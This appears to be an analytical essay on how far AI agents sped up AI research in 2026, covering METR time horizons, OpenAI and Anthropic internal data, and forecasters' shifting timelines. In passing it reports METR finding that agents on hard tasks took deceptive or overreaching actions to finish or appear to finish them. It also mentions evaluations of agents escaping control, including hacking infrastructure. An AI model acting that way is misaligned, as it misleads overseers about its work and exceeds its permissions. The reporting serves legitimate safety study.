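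METR had seen a similar contrast earlier in the year, which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes. Agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. On MirrorCode, for example, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the source code. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement. Part of the evidence came from eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. But METR was assessing the risk of agents escaping control, so it grouped strategic judgement with stealth and predicting an opponent, two skills that most research doesn't require.

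### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI instead analysed the tasks that people in its research organization gave to coding agents, as the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) explains. OpenAI estimates how long each task would have taken a person and groups the tasks by that estimate. An AI classifier then judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

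Leaving these out skews the statistics towards work with a visible result. If a researcher asks for a program, the classifier can look for signs that it ran, but a question about which of two experiments to try first may have no visible outcome, so it is left out. Success rates on research judgement could therefore be lower than the published figures.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

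The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", looks at where agents' performance is still uneven. The first two rows below show the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows are a rough conversion into time horizons.

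| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The conversion uses METR's curve and takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, as the typical lengths in the two groups. The second length is twice the first, so for October

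$$\beta = \frac{\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66, \qquad h = 2.8 \text{ hours} \times e^{-0.16/0.66} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

The 80% horizon is then $h\,e^{-1.39/\beta}$, or about 16 minutes. Two groups of tasks are too few to determine a curve with any confidence, and the 80% figures are for tasks much shorter than those in either group. Still, in this calculation the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly changed, so the same data can look like fast or slow progress.

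Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI describes people as "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Researchers still used agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. By November, some researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. For each workday of human labour, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays.

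OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of activity grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text that agents produced. Counting text understates the role of planning, because one page of decisions can direct a week of coding. But OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

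### Naam's argument about real tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data of this kind should replace forecasts based on benchmarks. He compares the data with METR time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's data, which come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

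Naam also gives a larger gap. The best model available on September 1 has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a similar answer.

The 133-fold figure compares the best model anywhere with the models that OpenAI's researchers used. The 33-fold figure compares estimates for the same models, so it is the fairer test of whether benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. If both figures use the same internal horizon, the benchmark estimate for the models OpenAI's researchers used is about 6.6 hours, and the 133-fold gap is four times as large only because it uses the best model's benchmark estimate instead.

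Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could help explain the larger gap, but not the matched one. There is also no similar data from Anthropic to settle the question, and Naam criticizes the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something that the data can't provide, or for a repair to a system the agent has no permission to change. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, no agent could have an 80% horizon at any length. METR removes broken tasks and bases most of its task lengths on successful human attempts, so its benchmark mostly avoids this problem. Impossible tasks would matter less in a comparison of 50% horizons. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week,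 about 18 times the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's data, although OpenAI's researchers may have been using other models as well.

The two measures may also differ in whose time they count. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small test. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold. Other errors in the human times probably matter less, since even a large systematic error changed horizons by a factor of only 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

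A large ratio between horizons can overstate the difference in ability. Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. If that also holds for work at OpenAI, going from 12 minutes to half an hour would require little extra ability. The remaining increase, from half an hour to 6.6 hours, is a factor of 13.

Naam acknowledges that defenders of the benchmarks can also object to the ECI. The index estimates a time horizon indirectly, and any error in the conversion carries over into the ratio. METR's direct measurements avoid that step, but they have the problem that most concerns Naam. The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR's tasks as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified".

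These answers could explain most of the gap, but the benchmark horizons would still not be a good guide to work inside companies. Naam is right that an agent with a 6.6-hour horizon on METR's scale can't be relied on for an employee's 6.6-hour task. His claim that the gap is growing is less certain, because he measures it at 80% success. In OpenAI's figures, the horizon at 80% success changed far less than the horizon at 50%, and it is also more sensitive to impossible tasks.

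### Why work with checkable results improved first

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. For a coding task, a program can run the model's code and compute a score in perhaps ten seconds. At that rate, a thousand computers could grade a million attempts in less than three hours. If the task were to design an evaluation, and an expert needed an hour to assess each design, grading a million would take about 500 years of full-time work.

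Choosing research directions is harder still, because even an expert may not know which choice was right. Suppose a good researcher's projects succeed 30% of the time and a mediocre one's 20%. By ordinary statistical standards, telling them apart reliably would take almost 300 finished projects from each. A company that waited a year for each result would learn very slowly which choices to reward.

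The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar change on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that set-up. But the analysis had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a change.

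AI agents can fail at tasks even when the results are easy to check. In OpenAI's figures, they failed at three quarters of the tasks involving serving code, although it is fairly easy to measure whether such code works and how fast it runs. Serving code has to fit into large existing systems, and in METR's 2025 trial, AI had trouble with large codebases and undocumented knowledge. Some of the gap between benchmarks and company work is therefore probably due more to missing context than to judgement.

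Cotra's HFDT allowed automatic scores, but human judgement stayed central because Magma wanted Alex to do many kinds of work that no program could grade. Current training puts more weight on automatic scoring, which is easy to repeat. The resulting models would probably be stronger at coding than Alex's evenly trained predecessors, and weaker at advice and research planning.

Cotra's August 2022 update is closer to this outcome than the story of Alex is, because in the update, coding models trained on short tasks speed up AI research first. These tasks have a short effective horizon, which is her measure of the delay before feedback. For a research direction, that delay can be months.

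Companies could shorten the wait by having people reward a plan as soon as they read it, as Magma might with Alex's business advice. But a model could then learn to write convincing plans instead of good ones. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. This makes work with no automatic check slower to hand over, because someone has to check whether an apparent success is real.

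### Open mathematical problems and the choice of research directions

In 2026 AI also succeeded at work at which the best human experts had failed. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes how one of the company's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions, or the flow can become infinitely fast or irregular at some point.

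Solving a problem like this takes some judgement, because most lines of attack lead nowhere and a mathematician has to choose one long before a complete proof exists. A model that finds such a solution must be choosing better than at random, since there are too many possibilities to try them all. This is probably the strongest evidence that training on checkable answers also improves some of the judgement needed to reach them.

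But proofs have a big advantage, because people can check whether they are correct. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and a checker can discard the failures. Now suppose the model suggests 5,000 research projects, of which five are excellent. A company would still have to find those five, and running all the projects would use up the computing power that good judgement is supposed to save.

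Someone had also chosen the problem already. The Navier–Stokes problem has been one of the Millennium Prize Problems since 2000, with an exact statement of what would count as a solution. A researcher at an AI company, by contrast, usually has to decide whether a question is worth asking and when the evidence is good enough to move on. In the essay reporting its mathematical result, OpenAI also wrote that people still set research priorities and judge results.

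People can keep making these choices while research speeds up a great deal. If choosing directions and interpreting results take up a tenth of researchers' time, and AI makes everything else take almost no time, they can do the same work up to ten times as fast. If those activities take up a quarter of their time, the limit is four times as fast. Cotra estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in research labour, so the pace could double with people still making every important decision, but only if those decisions had taken up no more than about a tenth of their time.

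OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Faster agents also produce more results for people to interpret and more next steps to choose between. To go far beyond a doubling, companies would probably need AI that makes good choices itself, or a way for people to make far fewer choices.

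## Anthropic in 2026: measuring whether AI speeds up AI development

OpenAI's records show which tasks its agents can finish, but not whether this makes its models improve faster. The most direct evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which published figures in June 2026 on how much its staff get done with AI and let METR study its internal records from August to October.

### Eight times as much code

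In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the shared codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

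Even if every line were as useful as before, research would not go eight times as fast. Suppose an engineer spends half of a ten-hour job on coding and the other half on work that AI doesn't help with, such as planning and discussing results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the job takes 5 + 5/8 hours, or about 5.6. The speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8$$

and even instantaneous coding could only double the engineer's speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it already, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and the staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

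But this calculation doesn't fully describe what happened at Anthropic, because it assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If the mix had stayed the same, engineers working 1.8 times as fast would have merged only 1.8 times as much code. They merged eight times as much, so they must be producing more code for each hour of other work.

METR's formula for a researcher's uplift, from Thomas Kwa's July note, allows for this change, so it gives an uplift of about 2.8 (the square root of eight) rather than 1.8 when half the work used to be coding. The result hardly depends on $\sigma$, which measures how readily coding can substitute for other work. It is 2.7 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 2.9 if $\sigma$ is 2.

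Much lower values of $\sigma$ give implausible results. If $\sigma$ were 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for GitHub developers, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast as before, and engineers would now spend only 1.5% of their time on it. Either coding replaces other work more easily at Anthropic than it does for those developers, or much of the additional code is worth little.

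Kwa thinks some of the extra code may be low-value. From METR's 2025 trial, he very roughly estimates that developers wrote 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. But he doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and it more than tripled in the next six months.

Getting from a researcher's output to the pace of research takes one more step, because experiments also need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

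$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for research. The whole chain then looks like this:

| Quantity | Increase | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic's count |
| Useful code, allowing for wordiness | 4.4 times | 8 ÷ 1.83 |
| Output per researcher | 2.1 to 2.8 times | square root of 4.4 or of 8 |
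| Algorithmic progress with the same computing power | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 2.1 or 2.8 to the power 0.55 |

Nate Rush, a lead author of the 2025 trial, thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. Rush suggests that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of the remaining code might have hardly any value. Those assumptions would give 2.7 times as much useful code, an uplift of 1.6, and algorithmic progress 1.3 times as fast. Kwa still puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5. His estimate leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, so the true uplift could also be higher.

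### Staff estimates and tests of research skill

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains.

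By October, staff estimates of the gain from the most capable internal model averaged about 12 times. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, this figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Staff were asked about different models in different ways in March and October, so the polls don't show that the gain tripled in seven months.

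Anthropic's tests of Claude fit the pattern of strong results on well-specified tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the same script for training a small AI model and asks it to make the script run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original script is, so real training runs would speed up far less.

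In another experiment, agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

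Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement using records of real work. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, more than two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be bad for Mythos Preview to make the better choice more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, because both models were tested on the same moments.

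Tom's Hardware criticized Anthropic for not separating AI's contribution to recent progress from the effects of computing power, data and human-led research. METR tried to separate them a few months later.

### What METR was allowed to see

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list of data, including measurements from different stages of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

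Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, mainly to analyze the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized a company's redactions.

METR chose the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

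Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled those points, because METR thought much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

METR was going to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and had given a snapshot of the company's own figures.

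### How benchmark scores become an acceleration

METR's published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI created the index because most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, so no single one can track progress for long. The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a simple form, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right is

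$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If $C$ equals $D$, the model gets half the questions right.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new model scores 90% on it and 50% on a harder one. If $a$ is the same for both benchmarks, the new model's capability is $\ln 9/a$, or about $2.2/a$, above the old one's, and the harder benchmark is more difficult than the easy one by the same amount. We can calculate this without testing the old model on the harder benchmark. If enough models share benchmarks in this way, a computer can estimate all the values at once.

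According to the notes on Anthropic's method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines its results with Epoch AI's public data, but few benchmarks overlap, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores of its leading models against time and fits a line with one bend:

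$$C(t) = C_0 + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-t_0)$$

Here $t_0$ is the date of the bend, $b$ is the slope before it and $b+c$ is the slope after it. The acceleration is $(b+c)/b$. Anthropic estimated that capability rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. If that was the slope before the bend and the slope after it is 1.9 times as steep, capability now rises by about 26 points a year.

METR compared the slopes before and after October 2025 and found these results:

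| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because a point on the index has no natural size. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than assumed, the index overstates recent gains. Brinsa notes that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone can't rule out a figure as low as 1.1. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly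 saturated.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make their scores a worse guide to real progress. Anthropic may also simply have sped up more than its rivals.

A slow period before October 2025 would by itself inflate the measured acceleration. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 16 points a year instead of 13.6, a new rate of 26 would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.6.

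Judging from the public models alone, it was also possible that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above the old trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate, but the later Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the trend. A lasting change looked more likely after METR added models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz reports that these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

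A steeper line isn't enough to tell why progress sped up. According to Epoch AI, the public index had already begun rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when companies began training models to reason with reinforcement learning. A new training method is enough to explain that speed-up, which was about as large as the one at Anthropic. The 2024 speed-up also came at the start of METR's comparison period, so METR was comparing the past year with a time when the whole field was already moving fast.

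### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It did not calculate this figure, and Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed on the figure of about two for the overall pace.

METR reached its judgement partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't responsible. Anthropic's training runs had been getting larger for years, and the old trend already included the effect of that growth, so compute could have changed the trend only if its growth had sped up.

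Hiring is harder to dismiss, because one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

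So AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported early signs that it soon might.

Tadepalli has raised the most serious objection to the 80%. Computing power for research, most of which goes on experiments, is separate from the computing power that trains the final model, and METR's public conclusion rules out only faster growth in training compute. If AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive, they have $K$ times as many ideas ready to test, so it pays the company to give them $K$ times as much computing power. In Greenblatt's model, progress then speeds up by

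$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, labour provides 55% of this gain and computing power 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to computing power.

Tadepalli assumes that additional computing power costs the same however much Anthropic uses. But to get more, Anthropic has to buy chips or divert them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less computing power and AI's share will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of each additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computing power.

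The two figures partly measure different things. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power because AI let them test more ideas, then without AI neither change would have happened, and METR's 80% could still be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for estimating what would happen if computing power ran short. With $K = 2$, progress is twice as fast if computing power for research also doubles, but only about 1.5 times as fast if it stays the same.

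The estimate of AI's own effect depends on which figures are used. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If AI's share is 44%, it would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast. If the true overall speedup is 1.3 times, even an 80% share would put AI's effect at 1.24 times.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details here too. Tadepalli accepts the finding but thinks it holds because Anthropic can keep adding computing power. This explanation gives some support to the reader who told Cotra in 2022 that computing power limits research more than human labour does. That limit hasn't stopped AI from speeding research up, but the speed-up may depend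 on how many chips Anthropic can buy.

METR's estimate also applies mainly to well-specified tasks. If models are improving more slowly at choosing research directions, a doubling on the index overstates progress towards AI that can run research by itself. METR said its estimate could equally be too low, for example if full automation is closer than it looks.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

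Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it is plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

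Such a threshold covers the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had ignored this possibility.

In April, Anthropic said that the acceleration due to AI was well short of a doubling. Its public August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

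METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Cotra, by contrast, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

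Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence about the present than it may seem, because a company that expects AI to double the pace of progress next year meets the policy's threshold even if progress today is only 1.5 times as fast. The announcement does show that Anthropic, which has seen all the redacted evidence, expects AI to double the pace soon if it hasn't already.

### The scenario's order of events

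In Cotra's simplified story, research moves at about its 2022 speed until Magma deploys Alex. At Anthropic, research sped up well before that stage, with models that still depend on people to choose goals and judge results. Magma keeps Alex in a closed lab setting until it is ready, while Anthropic's staff use new models for their own research before the public gets them, and sometimes use models the company never releases. Anthropic's experience is much closer to the gradual path Cotra actually expected in 2022.

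Cotra's scenario also involves a much larger speedup. Twenty years of innovation in six months would be progress at forty times the usual speed, while METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast. METR measured progress in AI models at one company, whereas Cotra was describing science and technology as a whole.

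## How forecasters changed their dates between 2022 and late 2026

Within about a week of METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, several forecasters moved their dates at least a year earlier. Some had moved the same dates later only a year before. Cotra's later forecasts are the closest check on the 2022 dates, because she chose those dates herself.

### What Cotra expected of 2026

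In October 2025 Cotra told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the world may be approaching an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. Her forecasts for single years are easier to check than that warning. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she came third out of more than 400 people in a survey that asked for forecasts about AI in 2025.

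On January 14, 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she forecast 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She gave a 10% chance that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of the year, with AI coming up with all the ideas and doing all the implementation.

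Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour time horizon in February, which meant that more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year had already happened. On March 5 she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

The faster trend was only part of Cotra's reason. A month-long project can be usefully split among several people, but a one-hour job, such as finding out why a test fails, can't, because each step depends on the result of the last. She suspected that most projects lasting many months are bundles of jobs that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Horizons measured in one person's hours might then start growing faster than exponentially.

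She doubted that this would fully work. People on a long project rely on a sense of the whole project that a list of tasks can't capture, and splitting six months of work cleanly enough for workers who lack it might take two months.

Her January forecast was too low, and her March forecast looks somewhat high so far, although METR's newest tasks differ from the ones she had in mind. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is roughly 40 hours, at the upper end of the range she gave in January. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the latest measured rate.

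She left her probability of full automation at 10%. After January, other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, had told her it was a bit high, but Opus 4.6 made it seem about right to her again. She considered full automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out 2026.

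### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

On November 6, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Extrapolated naively, she wrote, it implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on four premises:

1. *Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.* Cotra takes this from METR's assessment.
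2. *Researchers have therefore sped up by much more than a factor of two.* She notes that her very uncertain estimate of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.
3. *Better models will speed researchers up further.* They would have to do so even to keep progress at its new rate, because ideas get harder to find and the number of human researchers is growing no faster than it used to.
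4. *The acceleration compounds.* Faster researchers build better models sooner, and those models speed the researchers up again.

Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading and typing per calendar day. This helps more than having ten times as many staff, because the larger staff would have to coordinate. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

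The time needed for ten years' worth of progress depends heavily on compounding. Suppose a year's worth of progress now takes six months, which is the pace METR found. If the pace doubles again with each year's worth of progress, the next year's worth takes three months and the one after that six weeks, so ten years' worth takes about 12 months. If the pace rises by only 20% each time, ten years' worth takes two and a half years. If it stays at twice the old rate, ten years' worth takes five years. The three cases differ only in how much each gain speeds up the next one, which is much harder to measure than the current pace.

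Under Cotra's own assumptions, doubling the pace again, to four times the old pace, would require algorithms to improve four to seven times as fast as before. By her square-root rule, that takes 16 to 49 times as much research labour as before AI, even if ideas get no harder to find. The feedback loop can still accelerate, but only if each improvement in the models multiplies research labour several times over.

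Other researchers think overall progress would double with a smaller gain in productivity than Cotra's estimate of ten times. In the July note for METR, Kwa guessed that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive. If he is right, Anthropic's researchers have sped up less than Cotra thinks, so they are probably further from being replaced. But each further gain in their speed would also do more for progress. Cotra's higher estimate therefore doesn't consistently favour early or late dates.

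Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI R&D sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Such acceleration depends on whether better models add enough research labour to speed up the next improvement even when computing power stays fixed. On his reading, the evidence is better for Cotra's first three premises than for the fourth.

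### The AI Futures Project moves later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project is a research group that publishes its forecasts and revises them regularly. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the group's later updates define these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
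|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI fully automates AI R&D, and a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

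Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had a median of 2031 for TED-AI when *AI 2027* came out. In July 2025 he moved it to 2033, partly because of evidence from METR's trial that AI could slow programmers down. By November 2025 his median was 2035.

The group's new forecasting model caused much of the delay. With typical settings, the old model predicted that AI would fully automate coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. The main change was that the group now expected less acceleration from AI in the years before coding was fully automated. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the model changes had moved its dates more than new evidence had.

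In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

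In April, the dates themselves began to move earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Some of this came from measurement. METR's new task suite and the latest models showed faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Some of it was judgement. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. At one doubling every four months, lowering the bar brings the date forward by

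$$\log_2 3 \times 4 \text{ months} \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

without any change in how fast AI is improving.

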